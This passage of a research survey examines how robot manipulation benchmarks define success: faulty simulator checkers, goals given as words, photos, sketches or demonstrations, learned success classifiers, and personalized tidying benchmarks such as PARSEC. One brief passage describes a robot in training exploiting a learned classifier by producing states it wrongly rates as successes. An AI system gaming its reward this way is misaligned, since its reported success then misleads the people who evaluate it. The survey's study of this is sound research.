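Success rates on single tasks changed much more. In "click bell", the old checker relied on a contact that the simulator reports even across an air gap of up to 2 centimetres. X-VLA's success rate on this task fell from 95 to 20 per cent, and π0.5's fell to zero because its gripper stopped above the bell. All of LingBot-VA's successes still counted. In "move stapler pad", the task with the stapler turned by 5 degrees, Evo-1 went from no successes to succeeding in most attempts. An average over 50 tasks hides changes of this size, but they would matter to someone who wants a robot to press buttons.

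The number of defects also poorly predicts the number of wrong verdicts. Across the five policies on RoboTwin 2.0, the repairs changed 175 verdicts from success to failure. Success that did not last accounted for 50 of these, although the audit had attributed only one of the benchmark's 31 defects to this problem. Pressing without contact accounted for 92, and grasps inferred from the gripper command accounted for 15.

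### A manual audit of seven benchmarks

*Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found similar errors in a different way. Some methods speed up a robot's control model by approximating part of its calculations. This adds no ability, yet on some tasks the faster versions scored higher than the original. The researchers plotted the paths of objects against the regions that the checkers accept, and watched videos where something seemed wrong. They found 22 bugs and 4 design limitations in seven benchmarks, including RoboTwin, RoboCasa and RoboDojo. Nine of the bugs are mismatches between the instruction, the checker and the demonstrations.

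One task's instruction was to place a shoe on a mat, but the checker also required the toe to point the same way as in the scripted demonstrations. When the audit removed this requirement, the original model's success rate rose from 65 to 74 per cent, while the fastest version's rose only from 68 to 69. The unstated requirement had favoured the fastest version, which copied the demonstrations more closely.

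In another task, the robot had to pick up bottles and drop them into a bin. One of the faster versions knocked a bottle off the table, and it rolled into the region the checker accepts. The researchers added a test that the gripper had been above the bin within the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered it. That version's success rate fell from 28 to 22 per cent, while the original's stayed at 24. But the new test also checks how the bottle got into the bin, and a user who only wants the bottles in the bin might be content with one that rolled there.

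The audit also found errors unrelated to the robot's behaviour. In a task from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark with altered versions of older tasks, the instruction was to turn on the stove, but the checker required it to be off. In a RoboCasa task about arranging drinkware, some scenes counted as successes before the robot moved. Excluding these scenes lowered π0.5's success rate from 20 per cent to 0.

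Chen and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on a checker's cut-off. The checker for scanning an object allows a sideways error of 25 millimetres. At this setting, a faster version called ProbeFlow scores 36 per cent and the original scores 31. At 50 millimetres, the original scores 58 per cent and ProbeFlow scores 50. Because the instruction gives no tolerance, it doesn't determine which model is better at the task.

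The manual audit reversed the order of models on single tasks, whereas Song and colleagues found stable rankings over many tasks. These results are compatible because Song and colleagues compared policies whose average success rates on RoboTwin 2.0 ranged from 46 to 94 per cent, while the manual audit compared versions of one model that were often only a few points apart. Gaps that small may also be due to chance. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that most reported gains on LIBERO, the benchmark from which LIBERO-PRO descends, are not provably statistically significant. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 did better than LIBERO in that paper's audit, which looked for shortcuts and overfitting among other things, so a benchmark can evidently do fairly well on such tests and still have faulty checkers.

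### Taking the instruction as final

SimAudit takes a person's judgement as the correct verdict. When the instruction and the checker differ, Song and colleagues always change the checker. But the instruction may be faulty instead, particularly when a language model wrote it. In one RoboTwin task, the instruction was only to grab a red block with the left arm, while the checker required the robot to pass the block to the other arm and put it on a pad. The designer clearly wanted a handover. Chen and colleagues changed the checker for this task, but for a task about ordering blocks by size they kept the checker and completed the instruction. A rule that deletes every unstated requirement would also delete the legitimate ones.

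The two audits disagree about the RoboTwin task "adjust bottle". Song and colleagues report that the checker omits a required orientation. Chen and colleagues say that the instruction requires only grasping and lifting, and that the checker is too strict about whether the bottle ends up on the left or the right. The checker may have both flaws, or the two teams may have read different versions of the instruction, since RoboTwin generates many for each task.

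In ten of the 40 false successes, RoboTwin recorded a success while the robot still held the object. When Song and colleagues let these simulations run on with the gripper opening, every object ended up in the right place, so someone who watched for another second would have agreed with the checker. They still count these cases as defects because they judge the state at the moment of the verdict, and because a policy that stopped there would receive the same credit.

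Two annotators independently confirmed all 61 defects, but agreement was more likely because a case counted only if the error was clear from the pictures. An object resting 2 centimetres off-centre on its stand would probably have been excluded as a reasonable success. The audit therefore shows where checkers contradict an obvious verdict, but does not cover cases where the criterion itself is unclear and people might disagree.

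SimAudit may also have missed some clear errors. The annotators found no valid defect in a random sample of 50 rejected cases, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, or roughly 7 of the 120 or so rejected cases. The sample also could not reveal errors that the language model never guessed, and the model had only four guesses per task. The paper is a preprint from November 2026, so other groups have had little time to check the defects or the repairs.

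## RT-Sketch: the same arrangement given by words, photograph, drawing or demonstration

The benchmarks that SimAudit examined give the robot its goal as a sentence. A user could instead photograph the finished table, draw it, or do the task while the robot records the movements. Each form specifies different details, so the acceptable end states differ even when the user has the same arrangement in mind.

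| Form of the goal | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Words, such as "put the cup near the plate" | The relation between cup and plate | The side, the exact distance and the cup's orientation |
| Photograph | Every visible pixel, including lighting and irrelevant objects | Anything out of view, and which visible details matter |
| Drawing | The rough layout of the objects drawn | Exact positions, and whether an object missing from the drawing has to go |
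| Demonstration | One path and one end state | Which features of the path or the end state mattered |

Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *RT-Sketch*, compared goals given as words, photographs and drawings on a real robot. For words, they used RT-1, an existing robot policy that takes a sentence. They built two variants of it: RT-Goal-Image, which takes a photograph of the finished scene, and RT-Sketch, which takes a line drawing.

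### Training and scoring the three policies

All three policies learned from about 80,000 recordings of people steering the robot through office and kitchen tasks. The last frame of each recording can serve as the photograph of the goal, so no extra photographs are needed. Everything in that frame then becomes part of the goal, including a bag of chips that nobody touched.

To get drawings, the researchers traced 500 last frames by hand and trained a network to convert the rest. The network had already learned from 1,000 internet pictures, each outlined by five people. More than one outline can be correct, so part of the training penalized the network only for differing from the closest of the five. BEHAVIOR's partial-credit score handles multiple right answers in the same way.

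The tests covered six skills with 15 scenarios each. For every scenario the researchers prepared a starting scene, an instruction, a photograph of the finished arrangement and a drawing of it. They measured how far, in pixels, the centre of the moved object in the attempt was from its centre in the photograph. Sixty-two people who did not know the system also rated the attempts from 1 to 7 on the statements that the robot achieved "semantic alignment" with the goal, which they judged against the instruction, and "spatial alignment", which they judged against a picture.

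The pixel distance is measured at the frame that best matched the goal, not the last frame, and the two statements also refer to alignment "during the rollout". A robot that puts a can in the right place and then knocks it off the table can therefore score well. Sundaresan and colleagues tracked part of this problem separately by counting attempts in which the robot kept adjusting a scene so much that it risked disturbing it. The table gives the average error in pixels, with the number of such attempts out of 15 in brackets.

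| Test | RT-1 (words) | RT-Sketch (drawing) | RT-Goal-Image (photograph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.43 (0) | 3.49 (1) | 3.89 (5) |
| Pick an object from a drawer | 5.69 (0) | 4.77 (2) | 4.74 (3) |
| Open a drawer | 4.51 (0) | 3.34 (0) | 4.98 (1) |
| Close a drawer | 2.69 (0) | 3.02 (0) | 3.71 (1) |
| Knock an object over | 7.39 (0) | 5.36 (2) | 5.63 (6) |
| Stand an object upright | 7.84 (1) | 5.08 (0) | 4.18 (4) |
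| Move near, with distracting objects | – | 4.78 (2) | 7.95 (10) |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8.03 (6) | 4.45 (2) | – |

On most of the six ordinary skills, the drawing and the photograph led to similar errors, and the differences were small compared with the variation between attempts. The photograph policy retried excessively in 20 of 90 attempts, the drawing policy in 5 and the language policy in 1. The researchers attribute the photograph policy's extra retries to its trying to match the picture exactly. It kept moving objects that a user would probably have left alone.

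The results for standing a can upright show that a distance measure can favour the wrong outcome. RT-1 stood the cans up without regard to where they should go. The other two policies usually put the can in the right place but left it lying on its side. Their pixel errors are smaller because the measure uses the object's centre, which gives almost no information about its orientation. The human raters, who had the instruction, gave RT-Sketch a low semantic score. In SimAudit's terms, the pixel measure has a missing condition, because it doesn't test whether the can is upright, and an unstated requirement, because it tests for a location that the instruction never mentioned.

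### Ambiguous instructions

With ambiguous instructions, RT-Sketch's error was little more than half of RT-1's. Its semantic rating was 2.39 times as high as RT-1's, and its spatial rating 2.79 times. Since the scale ends at 7, RT-1 can have averaged at most about 2.9 on the semantic rating and 2.5 on the spatial one, so the raters generally thought it had failed.

However, only one of the three types of instruction was strictly ambiguous, such as "move apple near orange" with several oranges on the table. A second type, such as "move left apple near orange", identified the apple precisely but relied on words like "left", which RT-1 had not learned to use. The third type was abstract, such as "complete the rainbow". Even with several oranges present, RT-1 often picked up one of the objects in the instruction and did nothing more, which is a failure under any reading. The gap therefore reflects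 RT-1's small vocabulary as well as the limits of language.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence that handles requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" better than its predecessors. But however well a policy handles language, it cannot determine from "the orange" alone which of three identical oranges the user means. A drawing or a longer sentence can specify which one.

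### What a drawing leaves out

To test the effect of distracting objects, the researchers repeated the 15 scenarios for moving one object near another with five to nine extra objects on the table. RT-Sketch mostly ignored the extra objects, while RT-Goal-Image often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again. RT-Sketch's ratings were 1.5 times as high as RT-Goal-Image's for semantic alignment and 1.63 times as high for spatial alignment.

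The comparison put the goal photographs at a disadvantage. They came from the original scenarios, so they apparently showed a table without the extra objects, and the robot would have to remove those objects to match the photograph literally. The drawings did not show the extra objects either, but RT-Sketch treated the blank areas as irrelevant.

That interpretation was right in this test, but it would be wrong for a drawing of an empty table that means "clear the table". A blank area can mean either that nothing should be there or that it doesn't matter what is there, and the drawing alone doesn't show which.

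A user who doesn't care which object the robot moves can also express this by leaving detail out of a drawing. In one trial, the roughly drawn fruit could have been any of several on the table, and moving any of them would have been correct. The photograph showed one particular fruit.

The average results understate how much the quality of the drawing matters, because most of the drawings were traced over a photograph of the finished scene. When an annotator drew freehand, with the photograph alongside, the error for moving an object near another rose from 3.49 to 7.21 pixels. Ratings fell from nearly 7 to around 4, though this comparison had only five attempts per skill. A user at home would have no photograph of the finished scene. Sundaresan and colleagues suggest drawing over the robot's current camera view, which would help with the table's edges and the drawers, but the user would still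 have to draw the moved objects freehand in their new places.

### Goal images in current robots

In several recent systems, the user supplies only words and a model produces the goal image. π0.7 can use pictures of the near future, which a separate image model generates from the current camera views and the instruction for the current step. The image model generates new pictures when the step changes, or after four seconds. Ai and colleagues explain that "open the fridge door" does not specify how to grasp the handle, and that how a neatly folded T-shirt looks is hard to describe. In their tests, the pictures further improved performance on instructions with unusual wording or complex spatial references.

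*GIFT* (2026) adds a similar ability to existing policies by using an image editor to turn the first camera image into a picture of the goal. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) accepts a picture of an intermediate or final arrangement alongside the instruction. *AnySlot* (2026) reduces the picture to a single blue sphere, which software draws at the slot where the object should go. The policy that moves the arm always receives the same sentence, so the sphere alone determines the destination.

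A generated picture shows only one guess at what the user wants. If the instruction is "put the cup away" and the picture shows the cup on a shelf, the robot will put it there even if the user wanted it on the hook. One acceptable arrangement is enough to guide the arm, but using the same picture to test success would reject every other acceptable arrangement. In PROVE, Lyu and colleagues instead use generated goal images to help write the success criterion. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robot manipulation, describes goal images as often hard to obtain and prone to specifying too much or too little.

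In two other recent papers, *L2D2* (2025) and *Sketch-to-Skill* (Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), the user draws the path the robot should follow. Such a drawing helps the robot learn but gives little information about which results would be acceptable.

### Measuring the distance to a photograph

Each form of goal suggests a different success test. For a goal written as predicates P₁ to Pₙ, as in BEHAVIOR, the test is

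success(s) = 1 if P₁(s), P₂(s), … and Pₙ(s) are all true, and 0 otherwise.

For a goal image g, the usual test measures how far the final state is from it. In the general form that *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives, it is

success(s) = 1 if D(φ(s), φ(g)) < ε, and 0 otherwise.

Here φ converts a scene into a list of features, D is a distance between two such lists, and ε is the tolerance. The features may be the raw pixels or a summary that a neural network computes.

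Judging task completion by comparing raw pixels can give strange results. Suppose a user only wants the cup near the plate, and the goal photograph is 100 by 100 pixels. It shows a plain table with a cup covering 10 by 10 pixels beside a plate, and a napkin covering 20 by 20. Let D be the number of pixels that differ from the photograph.

| Final scene | Pixels that differ | Acceptable to the user? |
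|---|---|---|
| The cup is missing | 100 | No |
| The cup is one cup-width to the side, still near the plate | 200 | Yes |
| The cup is at the far end of the table | 200 | No |
| The cup is exactly right, but the napkin has moved by its own width | 800 | Yes |

Moving the cup changes 100 pixels where it was and 100 where it is now, no matter how far it moves. Removing it changes only the first 100, so the scene without a cup is the closest to the photograph. No value of ε gives the right verdict in all four cases, because a tolerance wide enough to accept the moved napkin also accepts a missing cup.

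A better choice of features can avoid some of these errors. Batra and colleagues recommend comparing the positions of objects and giving each relevant object its own tolerance. They also note that the distance can include rotation, which would catch the can on its side. But the designer then has to decide which objects matter, how much error to allow and whether rotation counts, none of which is in the photograph.

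### Learning the test from examples of success

A user can also provide many pictures of acceptable results and let a model learn what they have in common. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, call their version VICE. It treats success as an event e and learns the probability that the event has occurred in a given state. A test can then use a cut-off:

success(s) = 1 if p(e = 1 | s) > ½, and 0 otherwise.

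During training, a robot can use the logarithm of this probability as its reward, so it gets some credit for approaching success.

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. A single goal photograph would have sent it to the same slot every time. They instead provided 80 pictures of success that covered both available positions, and the robot learned to choose a slot based on where it started, usually the nearer one.

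Several varied examples narrow the criterion more than one does because they show which details can change. Suppose we describe a picture of a correctly placed cup by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the cup is near the plate, on the left, or blue. The user might require any subset of these features, so one picture is compatible with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 criteria. If a second success shares only six of the features, the other four cannot be necessary, and 2⁶ = 64 criteria remain. If a third leaves only three features common to all the pictures, 8 criteria remain. A second picture identical to the first would leave all 1,024.

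One of the remaining 8 criteria accepts every state because it requires nothing. Examples of success can rule out only criteria that are too strict, so ruling out loose ones takes examples of failure. Failures are harder to supply in advance, because a robot in training will search for whatever the classifier rewards. If it finds an unfamiliar state that the classifier wrongly labels a success, it learns to produce that state.

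VICE therefore uses the robot's own attempts as examples of failure and keeps updating them. Its classifier has the form

D(s, a) = p(s, a) ÷ (p(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and p(s, a) is the learned score for success. D estimates how likely it is that a state and action came from the user's examples and not from the robot. In one simulated test, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. With VICE it finished about 0.6 metres from the target on average. With a simple classifier, whose failures came only from random movements, it finished 2.7 or 3.9 metres away, depending on the training objective. The larger figure means that it ended up farther away than it started.

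These tests used between 500 and 10,000 examples of success, which is far too many for most users. Singh and colleagues used 80 and had the robot ask the user questions. At regular intervals, it showed the user the recent state that the classifier rated most likely to be a success, and the user answered yes or no. They chose these states because false successes occur only among states with high scores. With 25 to 75 questions per task, the robot succeeded in all ten trials at pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and shelving the book. Without questions, VICE had a success rate of 0 per cent with the mug, 100 per cent with the cloth and 60 per cent with the book, and a simple classifier had 0 per cent on all three tasks.

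The examples still have to cover the range of results the user would accept. VICE initially treats everything the robot does as a failure, even good results. If all 80 pictures had shown a book in the left slot, the classifier would probably have rejected one in the right slot. Asking the user could correct this, but the robot would ask only if that state scored highly enough.

Even a few examples can improve on pixel distance if the model has prior training on similar tasks. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) tested this with a simulated string of pearls that a robot had to arrange into a given shape. The researchers ignored the shape's position on the table because only the shape mattered. Using a classifier given five pictures of success per task led to a median error of 0.27, compared with 0.54 for pixel distance. The simulated images had a clean, fixed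 background, which favours pixel distance. The researchers found that pixel distance worked poorly on real images with new objects.

### One demonstration, two explanations

Suppose a person puts a cup down beside a plate that is on the left side of the table. The cup is now both near the plate and on the left, and the robot has to infer which of these mattered. A simple way to represent the person's goal is a reward with two weights:

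R = w₁ × near + w₂ × left,

where "near" and "left" are 1 if true and 0 if false. The demonstration gets the highest possible reward if the person cares only about the plate (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0), only about the left side (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1), or about both. It is also optimal if both weights are 0, because every result is then equally good. This is the same problem as the criterion that requires nothing.

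Ng and Russell analysed this ambiguity in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward from someone's behaviour. They characterized all the rewards that make a given behaviour optimal, and identified a key difficulty, which is that there are generally many of them. Repeating the demonstration a thousand times with the plate in the same place would not help the robot choose between them.

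Moving the plate to the right side of the table would show whether a person cares more about the plate or the left side. Someone who cares more about the plate will now put the cup on the right, and someone who cares more about the left side will leave it on the left. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a similar but general result for a class of problems that reward some randomness in behaviour. Perfect knowledge of how a person acts in one environment does not determine their reward, but demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can.

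If the person follows the plate to the right, this shows only that w₁ is at least as large as w₂. The left side could still matter as a secondary preference. To find out, the robot would need to see where the person places a cup when the plate is in the middle of the table, equally close to both sides.

Even then, the choice may have nothing to do with the finished state. The robot in the bookshelf experiment usually chose the nearest slot, although both slots were equally acceptable. Someone who watched it start from the left every time could easily conclude that books belong in the left slot. A person may put a cup on the left because that hand was free, and a robot that learns placement habits by observing a home can wrongly infer that the cup belongs there.

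## Tidying a home to one person's rules

A robot that tidies a room needs a destination for every object, but people who ask for a tidy room rarely list them. Researchers have supplied the missing destinations from either what most people do or what the particular user has done before. The acceptable end states differ between these two approaches, so the same room can count as tidy in one benchmark and untidy in another.

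### Preferences about pairs of objects

*Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, 2015) applies a method for recommending films to tidying. Collaborative filtering predicts what a customer will enjoy from the customer's own ratings and those of people with similar taste. The paper replaces films with pairs of objects. A rating of 1 means the user wants both objects in the same container, and 0 means the user wants them apart. Preferences about pairs carry over from one home to another more easily than preferences about places, because the number of shelves varies but most kitchens contain rice and pasta.

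The predicted rating of a pair by a user is

rating = μ + b_pair + b_user + s · t

Here μ is the average of all known ratings. The term b_pair is high for pairs that most people keep together, such as salt and pepper, and b_user corrects for people who generally give high or low ratings. The last term represents taste. It multiplies a short list of numbers for the pair, s, by a list for the user, t, and the software learns both lists from the ratings.

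Suppose half of all users keep coffee with flour and the other half never do. The average rating is 0.5, which matches neither group. With s = 0.5 for this pair, t = 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, and both b terms equal to zero, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the first group and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the second.

The researchers asked 1,284 people about 22 kinds of groceries. Each person answered "no", "maybe" or "yes" for about 30 pairs. Given 12 of a person's answers, the method predicted 64.6 per cent of the others exactly, compared with 49.8 per cent for a baseline that used everyone's average. Both confused "yes" with "no" in only about 2.5 per cent of predictions. The baseline's main weakness was predicting "maybe" too often, and two thirds of its "maybe" predictions were wrong.

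The software then uses the ratings to divide the objects among shelves. A user may want pasta with rice and pasta with tomato sauce, but not rice with tomato sauce. No arrangement satisfies all three wishes, so the software looks for a division that separates as few well-matched pairs as possible. In one test, 16 people rated every pair of 11 objects, so the software had no preferences to predict. Even so, only five accepted the resulting shelves without changes, and people moved two objects on average. Abdo and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent ratings, which make it hard to choose the number of shelves.

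A robot can also infer ratings by looking at the shelves. It records 1 for two objects on the same shelf and 0 for two on different shelves, so it counts accidental placements as preferences too.

### Positions rated by the user

Grouping does not determine where on a table a fork should go. In *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) addressed exact positions with a system called NeatNet. They had 75 people tidy scenes such as a dining table and an office desk in a simulator, then trained the system on data from 67 of them and tested it on data from the other eight.

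NeatNet represents a scene as a graph in which every object is connected to every other. A graph neural network, which can process any number of connected objects, reads the objects' names and positions and compresses the user's habits into a short list of numbers, the user vector u. A second network receives u and the names of the objects, and predicts a position for each. Training minimizes

loss = ‖predicted positions − actual positions‖² + β × KL

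The KL term penalizes user vectors that are far from a standard bell-shaped distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because u is short, it has to capture habits that affect many objects at once. In a plot of the vectors for the dining table, left-handed and right-handed users formed separate clusters.

Handedness probably also explains why averages did so badly with cutlery. Putting a missing fork at its average position across the training users gave an error of 15.1 centimetres, since the average of a fork on the left and a fork on the right is somewhere near the plate. NeatNet's error was 1.2 centimetres. Users agreed on where the plate goes, and there the average did slightly better than NeatNet, with an error of 1.6 centimetres against 2.0.

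As well as measuring distances, Kapelyukh and Johns had the eight test users rate how tidy each result was by their own preferences, from 0 to 10. For scenes the users had already tidied, NeatNet's versions averaged 8.76 and exact copies of the users' own arrangements averaged 8.51. Eight raters are too few to show that NeatNet was better, but the ratings do show that an exact copy isn't always what the user likes best. Kapelyukh and Johns explain that people place things a little crookedly, and that NeatNet straightens them using what it learned from others. A score based on distance from the user's own arrangement would have given the copy full marks and counted the straightening as an error.

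### A shared standard

In *Housekeep*, a benchmark by Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022), a simulated robot has to find misplaced objects and put them where they belong. The researchers collected judgements about where objects go in tidy and untidy homes, covering 1,799 objects, 585 places and 105 rooms. A place counts as correct for an object if a majority of annotators considered it correct. The same places are correct for every user, so the robot needs no information about the user.

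A majority rule can reject a placement that a large minority wants. If six of ten people accept only the cupboard for cups and four accept only a hook, the hook is wrong under the rule, although it is right in four of the ten homes.

Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, measured how much people agree when they arrange the same objects. In their online study, 63 participants dragged objects to places in a kitchen and a living room. For each pair of participants, the researchers divided the number of placements in common by the number of distinct placements the two had made between them. With ten objects and m placements in common, this overlap is

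m ÷ (20 − m)

The average was 0.27, or agreement on about four objects out of ten. It was 0.33 in the kitchen (about five out of ten) and 0.22 in the living room (between three and four). A shared standard is therefore easier to defend for kitchens, but even there two people put about half the objects in different places.

*RoboTidy* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 simulated household scenes, allows more than one correct container per object. Annotators listed the acceptable containers, ranked them by criteria such as function, safety and hygiene, and finalized the lists before any robot was tested. Any listed container counts as correct. This accommodates some variety, but the list is the same for every user.

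RoboTidy's separate manipulation tests measure only whether the robot completed a movement, such as picking up an object and placing it in a container, and not whether it sorted objects correctly. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 98 per cent of pick-and-place attempts. When Sun and colleagues tested movement and sorting together in simulation, another policy had a success rate of 68.4 per cent, but only 59.3 per cent of objects ended up in an acceptable container through a completed movement. Adding explicit sorting rules to the instructions raised these figures to 76.3 and 70.8 per cent.

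### A rule from a few examples

Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) returned to individual preferences with *TidyBot*, in which a language model infers a rule from a few examples of where a user puts things. If a user has put two shirts on the sofa and some socks and trousers in the closet, the model might write that shirts go on the sofa and other clothes in the closet. The robot then applies the rule to a shirt it has never seen. On the paper's benchmark of 96 scenarios, the method chose the right place for 91.2 per cent of new objects. In tests with a real robot, it put away 85.0 per cent of objects.

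Those figures date from 2023, and the benchmark suited the method. According to Ramachandruni and Chernova, the benchmark's preferences came from predefined rules, so there was a rule for the method to find. When they compared rule-based fridge arrangements with ones made by real users, the users were less consistent from one arrangement to the next.

### PARSEC: real people's shelves

Ramachandruni and Chernova therefore built a benchmark, PARSEC, from the arrangements of 72 people recruited online. The participants stocked pantries and fridges, arranged bathroom cabinets and dressers, and decorated display shelves. The study used 93 kinds of household objects. Each person arranged six sets of objects in one of 15 environments, and could leave out objects that seemed irrelevant.

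To create a test, the researchers hold back one of a person's six arrangements as the target and give the robot the other five as history. They remove some or all of the objects from the target, and the robot has to put them back. Varying which objects they remove turns 432 arrangements into about 110,000 examples, though the published tests use about 3,500 of them.

Three measures compare the result with the target. Placement accuracy is the share of removed objects that end up on the same surface as in the target. Scene edit distance is the smallest number of objects someone would have to move to reproduce the target exactly. The number of incorrectly grouped objects is the smallest number someone would have to move to restore the target's groups, regardless of which surface each group is on.

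Suppose the target has four mugs on the left shelf and three bowls on an identical right shelf, and the robot swaps the two groups. Placement accuracy is 0 and the scene edit distance is 7, the worst possible, but no objects are incorrectly grouped. A user who only wants mugs with mugs and bowls with bowls would be satisfied.

### Objects with several valid places

ContextSortLM, the researchers' own method, tries to handle this flexibility. A language model first writes rules for each of the five past arrangements. It then merges the rules into one structured list, which can give several valid places for an object instead of forcing the rules to agree. Finally, it chooses a place using both the list and the objects already on the shelves. In one example, a user has kept peanut butter on several shelves but wants it next to the bread this time. The model can identify the possible shelves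 from the past arrangements and choose the one where the bread is now.

The researchers also showed the predictions of four methods to 108 online raters, who first studied the user's past arrangements. The raters marked every prediction that perfectly matched the user's preferences.

| Method | Accuracy: one column of shelves | Accuracy: grid of shelves | Accuracy: mixed surfaces | Perfect match: one column (%) | Perfect match: grid (%) | Perfect match: mixed surfaces (%) |
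|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 40.5 | 37.8 | 60.7 |
| APRICOT, without questions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 45.2 | 43.2 | 7.1 |
| TidyBot, one random example | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 25.0 |
| ConSOR | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 26.2 | 24.3 | 28.6 |

APRICOT normally asks the user questions, but this version summarizes all five past arrangements as text. ConSOR uses only the objects already in place. Collaborative filtering and NeatNet each averaged 0.28 in environments they had seen in training. NeatNet had little training data because only about five people arranged each environment.

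ContextSortLM has the highest accuracy on every type of furniture, but on shelves of a single type the raters more often judged APRICOT's predictions perfect. On mixed surfaces, a 9-percentage-point gap in accuracy corresponds to a gap of nearly 54 points in the raters' judgements. These comparisons cover only 36 examples, and the raters were guessing at someone else's preferences, which some of them complained were unclear.

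The raters' answers also show that more than one arrangement can seem right. The researchers chose examples in which all four predictions differed, so at most one could reproduce the target. For a single column of shelves, the percentages of raters who accepted each prediction add up to 133, and 17 per cent of raters accepted none. Those who accepted any therefore accepted 1.6 arrangements on average. The figure was 1.8 for grids of shelves and 1.3 for mixed surfaces.

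PARSEC's accuracy measure counts a placement as correct only if the object is on the surface given in the target, even if the user would accept another. If a user chose at random between two shelves for 40 per cent of objects and always used the same place for the rest, a robot with perfect knowledge of the user would have an expected accuracy of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Nobody knows the real proportion, so ContextSortLM's average accuracy of 0.59 doesn't mean that the user would object to 41 per cent of the placements.

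### Leaving an object out

PARSEC requires a surface for every removed object, even though real homes contain things that don't belong on the given furniture. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) adds the option of leaving an object unplaced, which its system, APOLLO, treats as one more surface.

APOLLO first uses a small model that it trains on one user's past arrangements of one environment. The model learns a list of 32 numbers for every object and surface. It scores a surface by how well the object's numbers fit the surface, the things already on it and the rest of the scene, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If p₁ is the highest probability and p₂ the next highest, the margin is

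m = p₁ − p₂

When m is below a threshold, APOLLO passes the decision to a language model, which works like ContextSortLM. On the PARSEC benchmark, where the threshold was 0.15, APOLLO sent 23 per cent of objects to the language model. Its average accuracy was 0.61, against 0.59 for both ContextSortLM and the small model alone. The researchers chose the threshold by trying several on existing predictions, which may have slightly inflated this small gain.

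A margin can be narrow because the small model lacks information or because the user accepts more than one location. If the model gives the top shelf 0.45 and the bottom shelf 0.43, the margin is only 0.02, and APOLLO calls the language model even if the user would accept either shelf. The margin can't distinguish the two situations, but asking the user could.

To test abstention, Collin and Ayub created a synthetic benchmark called APOR. A language model played 30 imaginary users with ten styles of organizing, such as displaying as much as possible or keeping everything within reach. The model's choices in each role serve as the correct answers, and no human has checked whether real people would agree with them.

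| Method | All objects | Objects that need a place | Objects to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| APOLLO's small model alone | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| APOLLO | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

A robot that never moved anything provides a baseline for the scores for all objects. Averaged over the ten styles, the correct answer is "unplaced" for about 30 per cent of the objects the robot has to decide on, so doing nothing would score roughly 0.30, which is better than ContextSortLM. For the most selective style, doing nothing would score about 0.72, compared with APOLLO's 0.77. The separate scores are more informative and show that APOLLO chose the right surface for only a quarter of the objects that needed one.

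Abstention nevertheless addresses a real problem with placement data. One participant in the study by Fashae and colleagues put things on the coffee table because they didn't seem to belong in the living room. Without an "unplaced" option, this person would appear to like keeping them on the coffee table. But "unplaced" means only that an object doesn't belong on any of the listed surfaces. Someone who wants a tidy room still expects it to go somewhere, perhaps in another room.

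### One kitchen, three scores

The following example applies three standards to the same finished kitchen. The robot has put away five objects.

| Object | Robot's choice | Place most people accept | User's last placement | Places the user accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Hook | Cupboard | Cupboard | Cupboard or hook |
| Kettle | Worktop | Worktop | Worktop | Worktop |
| Bananas | Fridge | Fruit bowl | Fridge | Fridge |
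| Cookbook | Shelf | Shelf | Windowsill | Shelf or windowsill |
| Tea towel | Drawer | Drawer | Oven handle | Oven handle |

By majority custom, the kettle, the cookbook and the tea towel are in the right place, so the robot scores 3/5 = 0.60. By the user's last placements, only the kettle and the bananas are right, so it scores 2/5 = 0.40. The user accepts everything except the tea towel, so by that standard it scores 4/5 = 0.80.

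The choice of standard can also change which robot scores higher. A second robot that follows custom for every object scores 1.00 by custom. It scores 0.40 by past placement, because only the cup and the kettle match, and 0.60 by what the user accepts. The second robot therefore scores higher than the original by custom, the same by past placement, and lower by what the user accepts.

If users still accept their own past placements, a robot can't score higher for matching those placements than for choosing acceptable places, because every match is also acceptable. It can score lower, because some acceptable places don't match those placements. A score based on custom can be higher or lower than one based on what the user accepts.

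The last column is the hardest to obtain. Suppose a user chooses between two shelves with equal probability, and the robot has seen the object k times. The chance that it has seen the object on only one shelf is (½)ᵏ⁻¹, which is 50 per cent after two observations and about 6 per cent after five. A robot with a short history will therefore often mistake a flexible user for a strict one. A list of places for each object also can't express that a user wants the mugs together on either shelf, since it would allow them to be split between the two.

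### Reasons behind a placement

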